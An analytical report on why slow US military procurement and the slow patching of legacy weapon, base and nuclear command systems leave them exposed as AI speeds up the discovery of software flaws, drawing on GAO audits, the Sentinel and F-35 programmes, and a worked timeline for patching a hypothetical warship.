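# Slow military procurement and old weapon and command systems in the face of AI-enabled cyber attack

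## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Armed forces depend on software for nearly everything they do, but they are slow to change it. The best-documented case is the United States. Its major weapon programmes that have yet to deliver expect to need just over twelve years on average from their start to a first usable version, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Finding a flaw in software, by contrast, can now take hours. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), who had no coding experience, recounts using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. The worry is that an attacker with strong AI could break into military systems much faster than their owners can repair or replace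 them.

The two numbers measure different things, so the contrast between them is easy to overstate. Twelve years is the time to develop a new aircraft, ship or satellite. Repairing a flaw in an existing one need not take that long, though it can still be slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that officials of one programme said they were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Otto's six hours were spent on website software, whereas an attacker may never see a warship's code. A fair comparison would measure, for the same system, how long it takes to find and use a flaw and how long it takes to remove it.

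### Four claims

The case for thinking that slow procurement makes AI-enabled cyber attack more dangerous rests on four claims:

1. Military systems change slowly.
2. They contain flaws that an attacker can exploit.
3. AI lets an attacker find and use those flaws faster than the owners fix them.
4. Whoever gets such AI first could therefore disable a rival's forces for longer than would be possible if militaries were quick.

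A reader can accept some of these and reject others, since each needs its own kind of evidence.

The evidence for slowness comes from schedules and repair records. A military can be slow to replace a system and slow to repair it, and the two are connected. A military defines, develops, tests and buys a weapon or other system through an acquisition programme. When the programme runs late, the forces keep using the fielded system, which is the one they already have. GAO pointed out in June 2026 that every month of delay means another month with ageing equipment. Some of that equipment becomes a legacy system, with hardware or software so old that it is hard to support, change or replace.

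Testers check whether the systems contain exploitable flaws by trying to break in with the owner's permission. Age alone does not show whether a system has such flaws. GAO described in 2018 how US weapons had come to depend on more software and more network connections over time, and every exchange of information is a possible way in. A new weapon can therefore give an attacker more ways in than the old one did, so faster procurement alone would not solve the problem.

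The claim about AI concerns how quickly software flaws are found compared with how quickly they are fixed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that over 99% of the flaws this AI model had found were still unpatched. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the search had been going on for only about a month. But by May the model's developer and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that progress was limited by how quickly people could check, report and repair them. Defenders did the searching in this case, but attackers can use the same tools.

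The claim about a first mover, the state or group that first gains a much stronger AI-enabled cyber offence than its rivals, is the hardest to test because no one has observed such a case. It also does not follow from the other three claims. For it to hold, the first mover would have to reach many systems at about the same time, the effects would have to last long enough to matter, and the rival would have to lack other ways of hitting back. Much also depends on the lead, the period when only the first mover has the stronger offence. If the lead lasts three months, it hardly matters whether the rival needs one year or ten to repair its systems.

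Most of the open evidence is American, and much of it comes from GAO's audits of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The audits are detailed by the standards of military secrecy, but they have gaps. GAO left out of its 2018 report which weapons had which flaws so that it could publish the report, which also drew on interviews with nine programme offices that do not represent the rest. The yearly cost and schedule figures exclude classified programmes. The lack of evidence on other countries is a larger problem. If the United States turned out to be the first mover, China's or Russia's slowness would matter instead, and little of comparable detail is public about how long their forces take to repair anything.

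### Software in weapons and command systems

Engineers call most modern weapons cyber-physical systems, meaning machines that integrate computers with moving parts. Sensors take a measurement, software computes a response, and a signal drives a motor or a pump. Software flies aircraft, maintains the pilot's oxygen supply, aims missiles, and switches whole systems on and off. An attacker who gets into the software could alter its data, disable a component, or make the machine behave in ways its crew does not want. Crews may also be less able to take over manually than they once were. The US Navy, for example, has tried for decades to shrink its ships' crews, partly on the assumption that automation would take over manual tasks.

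Most weapons depend on a command system, which consists of the sensors, networks, software and people through which commanders learn what is happening and send orders. An air-defence missile in perfect order can be useless if its crew never receives the radar picture or the order to fire. Weapons can also depend on outside services such as satellite navigation. An attack on the command system or one of these services can keep a weapon from its mission without touching the weapon, so inspecting only the weapon will understate the danger.

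### The stages of a cyber attack

Specialists divide cyber attacks into steps in several ways. To judge what an attack could do to a military, it is enough to ask what access the attacker has, what flaw the attack exploits, what effect it has, and how long that effect lasts.

Access means a path by which the attacker's data or commands reach the target. The attacker may be a remote stranger, an insider with an account, or what the Defense Department calls a near-sider, someone with physical access but no permission to use the system, such as a visitor touring a Navy ship. Keeping a system off the internet (an "air gap") removes only some paths. People still carry data in on USB devices and discs, and radio and radar receivers are built to take in outside signals. Paths can also be indirect. The payment system of the US retailer Target had no direct internet connection, but attackers reached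 it in 2013 through a subcontractor for refrigeration, heating and air conditioning.

The path must lead to a flaw that lets the attacker do more than the owner intends. Attackers usually study the target beforehand, get in wherever it is easiest, and then extend their access. In 2015, researchers demonstrated this sequence on a Jeep Cherokee. They entered through an internet-connected component, moved to the internal network that links the car's core functions, and could then shut off the engine and control the brakes.

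The technical literature divides the effects of a cyber attack into three kinds: loss of confidentiality (the attacker reads what should be secret), loss of integrity (the attacker changes or deletes data) and loss of availability (the system stops doing its job). Loss of integrity may be the worst for a command system, because false aircraft on a radar screen can lead a commander into bad decisions before anyone suspects an attack, whereas a screen that has stopped working is obvious.

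How long the effect lasts depends a good deal on how quickly the defender can notice the attack, end it and restore what no longer works. A restart may clear a simple crash within minutes. Reinstalling wiped software takes longer, especially on equipment scattered across oceans, and repairing physical damage can take longer still. If the flaw remains, the attacker may come back. Timing also matters. An hour without air-defence radar is a nuisance on most days but could decide the outcome of a raid, and an attacker who already has access can wait for such a moment.

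### Flaws and repairs

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner does not want. Many are mistakes in code, but a factory-set password that nobody changed is also a vulnerability. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that the count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Most of these are not in weapons, but many weapons contain commercial and open-source software and inherit its vulnerabilities.

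Severity ratings are a poor guide to which vulnerabilities can wait, because attackers can chain several minor ones into a serious attack. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) reports a speech by Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence. He said that defenders used to concentrate on the critical vulnerabilities, but that because of AI, seemingly insignificant ones can now combine to do real harm.

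A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the defender has no fix yet, usually because the defender does not know about it. A program can be in use for decades and still contain one. The oldest that Carlini and colleagues mention had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which leaves anyone who has not yet installed it more exposed than before. The credit-reporting company Equifax lost the personal data of over 145 million people this way in 2017. The patch came out in March, and Equifax had still not installed it when attackers struck in mid-May. Defenders now have less time to install patches. The median time between a vulnerability's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of those that attackers are known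 to exploit fell from 8.5 days to five, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*.

Where a patch does not exist, or the owner cannot install it soon, the owner can use compensating measures, which are protections that reduce the danger of a flaw without removing it. Examples are disconnecting the system, restricting who can log in, and filtering the traffic that reaches it. In November 2026 a researcher using an AI coding tool found a critical flaw in Java, a widely used programming language, and Oracle shipped a patch on the day the details came out. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) quotes a security executive who still told organisations to put in place "compensating controls capable of blocking exploitation while patches are rolled out". Such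 measures have drawbacks for a military, because a ship that disconnects from its network is safer from intruders but its crew knows less about where the enemy is.

### Four kinds of military system

"Military systems" covers equipment that changes at very different speeds. It helps to separate office networks, base equipment, weapons and nuclear command, though they often connect. Linking a secure new system to an old one puts the new one at risk.

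Office networks carry email, personnel files, accounts and much of the paperwork of supply. They run largely on the same commercial software as any big company's networks. The makers issue patches regularly, and a patch that goes wrong usually causes only inconvenience. Of the four kinds, these networks ought to change fastest, but Stanton said that the US military had "postponed and deferred" the upkeep of its networks over three decades. Some caution is reasonable, because military networks carry more than office work. Stanton gave the example of an infantryman in a firefight whose radio depends on the network, and who could lose contact if an AI agent made a change that its operators did not understand. Rushed patching also carries risks. Hendrix and Faler list the US National Security Agency among the organisations that suffered outages in one week of November 2026, and take the outages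 as a hint that hasty patches are breaking things.

Base equipment includes the power supply, water, heating and fuel pumps. Computers that run physical equipment like this are called operational technology (OT). Designers intended many of these computers for trusted surroundings and gave them no security features. Updating one may mean interrupting the power or water it controls, so operators have a strong reason to leave it alone. Weapons also contain OT, for instance in a ship's engines and fire-suppression system, and in 2018 defence officials told GAO that programme offices might not know which OT their weapons contained.

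Weapons take even longer to update, for mostly sound reasons. A faulty update to an aircraft or a missile could be catastrophic, and changing one component can disrupt others, so engineers test for longer. Weapons are also spread around the world, and some can take new software only when they return to particular places. Some therefore operate, possibly for extended periods, with vulnerabilities their owners know about.

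Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the satellites, radars, aircraft, radio links and command posts that warn of an attack and carry orders to launch nuclear weapons or to stop. It has an unusually narrow margin for error because it must deliver a genuine order under the worst conditions and must never deliver a false one. Any change has to meet both requirements, which favours keeping old equipment that is well understood. NC3 is also the kind of command system with the least public information. GAO's list includes the E-130J, an aircraft that will relay orders to submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and even the date on which the US Navy expects it to be ready for use is classified.

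## Why a major weapon takes more than a decade to deliver and serves for decades

The US Defense Department buys most major weapons through a fixed sequence of steps, with a formal review before each large commitment of money. GAO calls this linear development, because each step builds on decisions from the step before and programmes seldom reopen them. Sticking to early decisions causes more problems for a ship's computers than for its hull, because a computer design is old after ten years while a hull can stay sound for forty.

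### From requirement to first delivery

A programme starts from a requirement, which states what the weapon must do, such as how far it must fly or what it must be able to hit. In linear development, the armed service writes the full requirement at the outset and then measures the programme against it. The programme must also win a place in the Pentagon's budget plans, which run years ahead. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) points out that a programme must therefore secure long-range funding before anyone fully understands what the weapon will take to build.

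At Milestone B, senior officials approve the start of full development and a baseline for cost, schedule and performance. The contractor's engineers then work out the detailed design. At this stage they usually choose the processors, memory, data links and software architecture, meaning how the software is divided into components and how those components exchange data.

The contractor next builds prototypes and integrates the hardware and software. Developmental tests check whether the weapon meets its specification, and operational tests check whether ordinary crews can use it in realistic conditions. Production starts at a low rate and speeds up after a further review. Auditors watch the date of "initial operational capability" ("first delivery" for short), when some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it.

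In practice the later steps overlap. The Air Force decided in April 2026 to start producing its T-7 training jet, although most of the developmental testing will not finish until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. If those tests reveal a serious fault, the Air Force may have to fix aircraft it already owns.

Changing a weapon's computers becomes more expensive the later it happens. A new processor may need more power or cooling, and software written for the old one may need rewriting. Engineers then have to repeat tests that the weapon has already passed. Once production has begun, the copies already in service also need refitting, wherever they are.

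A weapon's electronics can become obsolete early in its life, as those of the StormBreaker guided bomb did. Its makers had to update them, and programme officials told GAO that fitting the new parts posed a high risk to the production schedule. The officials expect the necessary tests to last until November 2027. The bomb became ready for use on the Navy's F/A-18 fighter only in January 2026. It is not yet ready for use on the F-35, partly because the aircraft's software still has to be changed.

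Designers can plan ahead to make a weapon easier to change later. In a modular design, components join through standard connections, so engineers can replace one without redesigning the parts around it. The Army's HADES surveillance aircraft carries its mission equipment in a detachable housing, and officials told GAO that this will let them make changes in months rather than years. Most of the programmes GAO questioned reported using or planning a modular approach. How much this helps will depend on whether the computers are among the parts that are easy to replace.

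Suppose a programme starts in 2026, fixes its computing design in 2031 and makes its first delivery in 2038, which is about the average time. The design is seven years old when the first crew receives the weapon, and 27 years old after twenty years of service. The 2031 date is an assumption, but moving it by a year or two changes little. The table compares this programme with one that runs twice as fast and one that replaces the computers partway through the weapon's service.

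| Case | Computing design dates from | First delivery | Twenty years of service end | Age of the design by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average schedule | 2031 | 2038 | 2058 | 27 years |
| Every step twice as fast | mid-2028 | 2032 | 2052 | 23½ years |
| Average schedule, with new computers designed in 2045 | 2045 | 2038 | 2058 | 13 years |

Halving the schedule takes only three and a half years off the final age, because most of the ageing happens in service. Replacing the computers once takes off fourteen years. Patches can keep the software on old hardware current as long as the processor has room for them and somebody still supports the operating system, but both conditions get harder to meet as the decades pass.

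### What the delivery figures show

The average of just over twelve years comes from GAO's July 2026 assessment, which covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, with planned spending of more than $2.4 trillion. The average is calculated only for the 75 that are major defence acquisition programmes. Of these, 43 had made their first delivery, after an average of 132 months, or eleven years. Another 17 had not yet delivered and were expected to take 149 months. The remaining 15 had either no date to report or a classified one.

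These two averages do not prove that procurement has slowed by a year and a half. Any group of unfinished programmes contains a disproportionate number of slow ones, because the quick ones have already finished. However, the 149 months is a forecast, and such forecasts tend to be too short. In its assessment the year before, GAO found that 24 of the 30 programmes yet to deliver had postponed their delivery dates since their first full estimates.

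The official dates now seem to understate delays. In the latest assessment, only two programmes formally postponed first delivery by more than a year, compared with six in the previous one, but eight others postponed steps that lead up to delivery, such as operational testing or the decision to begin full-rate production. The Columbia-class submarine's official date for first capability has slipped by six months, while the programme estimates that the lead boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. The average excludes six further programmes that have no new date, and GAO expects it to rise.

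### Why programmes go on being late

Programmes told the auditors that part of the delay came from immature technology, faulty software and poor test results. But GAO's June report, which tries to explain the pattern, puts much of the blame on incentives. If a programme does not commit its money quickly, another programme may get it, so managers have a reason to sign large contracts early. Officials also want to keep defence manufacturers in business. And the department too often judges success by how much it has spent rather than by what the forces have received.

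Early reviews do little to correct this, because they rely more on paperwork and promises than on working equipment. Optimistic assumptions can make a programme appear to be on track for years. When those assumptions prove wrong, the Pentagon generally buys fewer copies, settles for less capability or accepts a deficient system years late. GAO calls this "fail slow", whereas commercial companies usually drop a bad idea before it becomes expensive.

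The Navy took up contract options worth over $3.4 billion for six Constellation-class frigates before completing the basic and functional design, and in November 2025 it stopped work on four of them. OCX, a new ground control system for the GPS satellites, matters more for cyber security because it was mostly software. The Space Force cancelled it in April 2026 after more than 13 years and $7 billion. It will improve the existing ground system instead, so software that OCX was meant to replace will keep controlling the satellites.

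GAO recommends iterative development, in which a programme delivers a basic version early and improves it in repeated rounds. There is a good case for this, but the evidence is weaker than GAO's confident tone suggests. GAO drew the practices from 14 leading companies chosen partly for their success, so the sample cannot show how often companies that worked the same way failed. A phone maker can also sell a basic model and improve the next one, whereas half a missile-warning system may be of little use. GAO also does not estimate how much of the twelve years is due to bad incentives and how much to difficult engineering.

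### Sentinel and the missile it is to replace

Minuteman III, the land-based part of the US nuclear force, entered service in 1970, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. Military Times' *US Air Force may keep Minuteman III nukes operating until 2050* (2025) reports that the Air Force has 400 of the missiles deployed. The Air Force is developing a successor, Sentinel, with its own command and control equipment, silos and launch centres. Sentinel is larger than most programmes, so it is not typical, but it shows how a late replacement keeps an old system in use.

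The Pentagon approved Sentinel's full development in September 2020. The original estimates were about $77.7 billion and a first capability in 2029 (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). By January 2024 the projected cost had risen to about $160 billion. The increase triggered the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress and review a programme when its cost per unit rises too far. In July 2024 the Pentagon decided that Sentinel was too important to cancel, but it withdrew the 2020 approval and told the Air Force to restructure the programme.

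More than two years later, the restructuring is still going on. The Air Force has put the cost at no less than $141 billion, a figure that GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) treats as uncertain. New estimates were not ready in September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. The Air Force aims to regain approval for full development by the end of 2026 and to have a first capability in the early 2030s. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported on 5 December that the approval was near. If it comes on time, Sentinel will re-enter full development more than six years after first entering it.

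Most of the extra cost comes from infrastructure rather than from computers or the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of Minuteman's infrastructure, but found that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to dig new silos. It now plans 450 of them, up to 120 on land it does not yet own, and has had to reopen its environmental review (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). When a programme combines new electronics with new construction, construction problems can delay the electronics.

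Software could still cause a separate delay. GAO found that the programme had completed about 18 percent of the code, a total that had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had returned to the software requirements. More of the code than the programme had projected will need nuclear certification, the special checks for software that could affect a nuclear weapon. The programme also has no approved cybersecurity strategy, although it plans to update its strategy when it returns to full development. The slow start does let engineers build in protections that would be expensive to add later. Officials mention zero trust, a design that checks every user, device and request even inside the network.

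Sentinel's first flight is now planned for several months earlier than before, but from a pad above ground instead of a silo. In September 2026 the programme stacked an inert missile upright, and *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reported that flights would begin in 2027. The plan a year earlier was for a first flight from a silo in March 2028. The first five flights will now use the pad, and the first silo launch has moved to the third quarter of fiscal 2030 (April to June 2030). Flying sooner lets engineers learn sooner, so the change may be sensible, but it does not bring the complete system forward.

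Minuteman III has to stay in service until Sentinel is ready. The Air Force had expected to retire it in 2036 but may now need it until 2050, when the system will be 80 years old. In 2021 the admiral in charge of US nuclear forces said there was "no more margin" for keeping it. Arms Control Association's *GAO* reports that by 2025 Air Force officials were confident it could serve until 2050, though they did not know how fast some of the ground electronics would degrade. Neither statement settles whether the missile can last, because such officials have reason to sound pessimistic while they are asking for a replacement and optimistic once it is late.

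Minuteman is hard to maintain partly because its records are scattered. In July 2026 the Air Force asked industry for an AI tool to bring together data on the missile held in "approximately 60 disparate and disconnected systems", including local hard drives (Breaking Defense, 2026). Earlier attempts to centralise the data had failed. Scattered records could slow the Air Force's response after someone finds a flaw, because engineers first have to establish which parts are affected and where they are. They do not make the missile itself easier to break into. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) found that the Air Force had no risk management plan for the move from Minuteman to its replacement.

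### The cost of keeping old weapons running

Spare parts, maintenance, contract services and personnel make up about 70 percent of a weapon's lifetime cost, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026). Security upgrades have to compete with these expenses, although the figure does not show that money for security is short. Fixing a known flaw in a computer is easy to put off because the computer may work normally for years, whereas a missing part keeps an aircraft on the ground and its commander notices the same day.

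Extending a weapon's life makes the competition harder. The Pentagon reviewed 36 systems for fiscal years 2023 and 2024 and found critical growth in operating and support costs in 14 of them. "Critical" means the cost estimate had risen by at least a quarter since the latest independent estimate, or by at least half since the original baseline. Longer service lives were among the causes. Congress has since dropped the requirement to include this cost growth in the yearly reviews, so outsiders may find the growth harder to track.

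In the June report, GAO describes a vicious cycle in which the Pentagon spends money on old systems because the new ones are late, which leaves less money to fix the problems delaying them. Engineers are also scarce, because the same companies often have to maintain the old equipment while developing its replacement.

Over-optimistic delivery dates make this worse by weakening the case for upgrades. New computers installed in Minuteman III in 2028 would have had eight years of use if the missile retired in 2036, and would have 22 if it lasts until 2050. A manager who expects retirement in 2036 could reasonably reject an upgrade that would be well worth having if the missile lasts until 2050. If the replacement always seems to be a few years away, the upgrade may never look worthwhile.

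Upgrading old weapons can also go badly. The Navy has spent about $3.7 billion since 2015 modernising seven Ticonderoga-class cruisers. It will finish only three, and none will serve the five extra years the Navy wanted. About half of the money, $1.84 billion, went on four ships that the Navy retired before they deployed again.

Even a software update that saves money can take a long time to reach every unit. The Army has one that corrects a main maintenance problem of a remotely operated gun mount for combat vehicles. GAO estimated that installing it everywhere would save more than $130 million over about 30 years, yet in April 2026 some units still did not have it. A lack of money can hardly be the main obstacle, since the update pays for itself. It was not a security patch, however, and the Army might treat an urgent one differently.

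### Earlier reforms and the one of November 2025

The Pentagon has already tried to speed up procurement with a rapid pathway, the middle tier of acquisition, which lets programmes that should be ready within five years skip some of the usual process. GAO counted 23 large programmes on this pathway in 2026, worth at least $49 billion.

The rapid pathway's results have been mixed at best. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies. The auditors rate technology readiness on a nine-level scale and generally count a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of the 18 entered with technologies at level 3 or 4. Seven of the eight such programmes still on the pathway have technologies that need further development before the forces can use them. The programme to give the B-52 bomber new engines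 began on the rapid pathway and is now expected to take 14 years from that start to its first capability, longer than the average for ordinary programmes.

The F-15EX fighter went from the rapid pathway to full-rate production within five years. It is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, and its technology was already mature when it entered the pathway. The pathway seems to save time on paperwork but not on developing new technology. GAO recommended that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

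The Secretary of Defense went further in November 2025, abolishing the joint system for writing weapon requirements and telling each service to review its own process within 90 days. The Acquisition Transformation Strategy, issued the same month, calls for modular designs, test plans suited to each programme's size and type, and portfolio managers, who oversee groups of related weapons instead of single programmes. It also considers a new route that could use commercial products to deliver, within 24 months, everything needed to find and strike a target. The defence act for fiscal 2026 put part of this into law, requiring portfolio managers to develop weapons in repeated rounds and letting them end failing programmes.

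The reform could both help and harm cyber security. Modular designs would make it cheaper to replace computers in weapons already in service, which the dated example suggests is worth more than a faster start. Commercial products arrive sooner but bring their own vulnerabilities. Shorter test plans would do more harm than good if programmes saved the time by searching less thoroughly for flaws.

In June 2026 GAO judged it "too soon" to see tangible results from the reform. There is reason to doubt they will follow, because nearly all the recommendations GAO made in three reports between March 2022 and December 2024, which called on the department to build iterative development into its acquisition policies, remain unimplemented. Of the 48 programmes GAO questioned for the July assessment, only 16 had begun or planned a basic first version that fully met its criteria. Most of the 48 also reported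 problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not refilling vacant posts, which makes it harder to change their methods. This reform does have the advantage of a legal mandate and managers with the power to stop a programme. But 43 of the 75 major programmes have already reached first delivery, and writing requirements better will not by itself change the computers inside those weapons.

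## How a known flaw in a fielded system gets fixed, and where the time goes

A military can make a weapon safer by repairing it, without waiting for a replacement. Fixing a software flaw takes about seven steps. Somebody reports the flaw, officials work out who may change the code, engineers write a patch, testers check it, a security official approves it, the patch goes out to the units, and technicians install it when each ship, aircraft or missile is free. Only one of these steps is programming, so faster programming shortens the total time less than one might expect.

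Suppose a tester finds a flaw in a warship class's engine-control software that lets anyone on a ship's internal network stop the engines. This example is hypothetical, but the Navy does worry about such attacks. An official in its cyber security programme office told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that operational technology (OT) controls propulsion, navigation, weapons and aviation operations on Navy vessels, and that attacks on it "could prevent mission execution".

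### Finding out who can change the code

Secrecy causes the first delay. A description of how to stop a warship's engines would be useful to an enemy, so the tester puts it in a classified report. The engineers who wrote the software may work for a subcontractor and lack the clearance to read the report or an approved computer to open it on. Some of the secrecy has little to do with danger. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a Georgetown University policy brief, describes offices that keep unclassified security paperwork only on classified networks and put restrictive markings on blank forms.

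The Navy also has to find out which ships run the affected version. That takes an afternoon if the records are good, but if they are as scattered as the Minuteman III's, someone may have to ask each ship's crew.

The Navy then needs the source code, the human-readable form of the program that engineers edit, and the right to change it. Buying a weapon does not automatically include the code, and the contract may let the Navy use the software but not change it, in which case only the manufacturer can make the repair. If the contract does not cover security repairs either, the two sides have to negotiate a price, and a manufacturer with no competitor for the work has little reason to hurry.

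It is hard to say how often this happens, but contracts do seem to be vague about security. Carroll cites a 2021 GAO review in which three of five weapon programmes had signed contracts that didn't state what the security process would require. Some told the contractor only to be "cyber resilient". Contractors said that such phrases "do not provide enough information to determine what the government wants". When the requirements become clear later, the programme has to amend the contract, and its schedule changes. Programmes can also depend on the maker for decades. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) lists heavy reliance on contractors among the problems that a $13.7 billion change in the fighter's support strategy is meant to address.

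### Writing the patch and testing it

Once engineers have the code, they may need to change only a few lines, but showing that the change does no harm takes more work. For the warship, they would run the patched software on a copy of the engine controls ashore, then on one ship in harbour, then at sea. For aircraft software, airworthiness rules require them to show that the aircraft is still safe to fly, and for weapon software they have to check that nothing can fire or explode by accident. Engineers repeat many of these checks even after a small change.

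The F-35 fighter has the best public record of how long military software takes to get from testing to the forces. It comes from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, known as DOT&E. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* compares the three latest versions of the software that most of the aircraft use, as of the end of September 2025:

| Software version | Test builds planned | Test builds needed | First test flight to release |
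|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months |
| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | more than 45 months, not yet released |

In an earlier assessment, DOT&E said the programme originally planned to release a new version every six months, which it later stretched to twelve. Testers stopped work on 30R08 in February 2024 because it was unstable and had critical faults, and full operational tests began only in September 2025. During that last year, testers wrote 17 reports of faults in its functions, many of which had worked in earlier versions. A security patch could also break functions that worked before, so skipping the repeat tests would be risky.

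These were large upgrades with new combat functions, so they do not show that a small security patch for the F-35 takes 13 months. A programme can issue an urgent fix separately, but each separate release needs its own tests. Managers therefore have a reason to put the fix into the next big version, where it has to wait for everything else in that version. The wait can be long. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that Block 4, the upgrade programme that includes these versions, was at least five years late.

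Security testers are also scarce. The F-35 test team carried out three of the nine cyber test events DOT&E had scheduled for fiscal 2025, mainly because it had lost many of its people. Such teams look for new flaws and can also check whether a repair has fixed an old one. They seldom get a flyable aircraft, since a cyber test may damage it, and have had to use permanently grounded ones that software developers also need.

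### Authorization to operate

A US military system needs a formal approval, called an authorization to operate (ATO), before it may run on a network. The process starts with a decision on how sensitive the system's information is. The programme then picks the security requirements that apply, usually several hundred from a catalogue of more than 1,000. It puts them in place and documents them, and an assessor checks the result. Finally, a senior official accepts the remaining risk on the government's behalf, usually for one to three years.

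Nobody seems to know how long authorization takes on average. Carroll searched public and internal government records for official figures and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. A practitioners' guide cited by FedTech (2025) puts a first authorization at six months to three years, with delays sometimes costing more than $1.5 million per system. Carroll reports a security company's survey of 20 of its own projects, in which the process took up to 36 months and more than half of the projects lost time waiting for passwords or access to the right website. Neither source is representative. People also measure from different starting points, with programme managers counting from the signing of the contract and approving officials from the arrival of a complete file.

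Part of the delay is time spent waiting for an official who may be responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff. At least one programme found an official with a backlog of over a year. The official is held responsible for a breach but not for a delay, so asking for another document is always the safer choice, and this lengthens the wait. The programme manager, who is held responsible for delays, works under a different chain of command. The two roles are separate so that cost and schedule pressure does not override security, and ending the separation would bring that danger back.

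The figures above are for first authorizations, and the warship in the example already has one. A patch may have to go back to the official for review if it counts as a "significant" change, a term the rules do not define precisely. Carroll illustrates the effect with a hypothetical manager who can either install an update and hope the official agrees afterwards, or hold it back for months while the forces do without it. Carroll based the story on practitioners' experiences, but the delay of months is not a measured figure.

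In one account of a real case, a former intelligence officer said critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process", and believed the faulty software had led to civilian deaths. This is one person's belief, which outsiders cannot check, and the fixes were for operational faults rather than security flaws. The account does show that repairs to software already in use can be delayed by the ATO process.

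Re-approval can also be quick. Some programmes advertise an "ATO in a day", and Carroll accepts that these cases exist. They nearly always involve teams that already had an approval, a working relationship with the official, and software that tests each change automatically. Modern office software can meet those conditions, but a ship's engine controls, designed before anyone expected to update them often, probably cannot. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, complained that an authorization reflects a single moment although software changes with every patch, and in 2025 called the approval system "archaic".

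### Getting the patch to the equipment

An approved patch gives no protection until it is installed. F-35 maintenance crews use a logistics system called ALIS, and in June 2024 the programme began sending out a version meant to fix critical security problems and replace obsolete components. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reported that the programme expected the last units to have it between July and November 2025, 13 to 17 months after the first. This is probably the closest public parallel to the warship's patch, although the update was unusually large and the completion dates were forecasts.

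Release schedules add further delay. For the successor to ALIS, the programme planned a new release every six months but allowed 18 months to develop each, so several were in progress at once. It intended to settle the contents of the first in October 2024 and release it in the summer of 2025, with the second to follow in early 2026. Despite the six-month schedule, a flaw discovered in November 2024 would therefore have waited more than a year for a regular release, unless the programme made an exception.

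Some units cannot receive patches over a network. A submarine on patrol stays quiet to avoid detection, and a ship may have too little satellite capacity for large files. The Navy is changing this where it can. MeriTalk reports that networked operational technology (OT) allows remote monitoring and continuous updates, and that the Navy is moving the harder security tasks from sailors to central teams. But an attacker could also use the connection that carries the updates, so the faster repairs come with more exposure to attack.

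The equipment also has to be available. Crews don't want to restart a ship's engine controls while sailing near an enemy, and a missile on alert may have to come off alert while technicians work on it. Commanders are less willing to give up equipment when it is in short supply. In fiscal 2025 the F-35 fleet could perform at least one of its missions only 44 percent of the time, down from 67 percent in 2021, according to GAO. Technicians may also be unable to test new software properly on a broken aircraft until it is repaired.

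### A worked timeline for one ship

The durations below are assumed values for the invented engine-control flaw on a single ship. In the quick case, the contract covers repairs, the security official treats the change as minor, and the ship is in port. In the slow case, none of these conditions holds, and the ship leaves on a seven-month deployment just before the patch is ready.

| Step | Quick case (weeks, assumed) | Slow case (weeks, assumed) | Evidence behind the slow figure |
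|---|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw and list the affected ships | 1 | 8 | None |
| Settle the contract and access to the code | 0 | 16 | None |
| Write the patch | 2 | 12 | None |
| Test it ashore and on one ship | 4 | 26 | Officials told GAO in 2018 that full tests can take months |
| Get security approval | 1 | 26 | Carroll's hypothetical manager waits months |
| Send the patch to the ship | 0 | 4 | None |
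| Wait for the ship and install | 2 | 30 | Assumed length of deployment |
| Total | 10 | 122 | |

The times range from ten weeks to about two years and four months. Even the shortest is long compared with the median of five days that Rapid7 found between a vulnerability's publication and its appearance on the government's list of exploited flaws. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Navy, because flaws in warship software are kept secret where possible, so an attacker would have to find the flaw independently or steal the report.

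In the slow case, writing the patch takes 12 of the 122 weeks. If an AI model wrote it instantly, the total would still be 110 weeks. Running the security review alongside the tests, instead of after them, would save 26 weeks, more than twice as much as instant patch writing. Settling the contract before anyone finds a flaw would save 16 weeks. The exact savings depend on the assumed numbers, but those would have to be quite different for patch writing to be the main delay.

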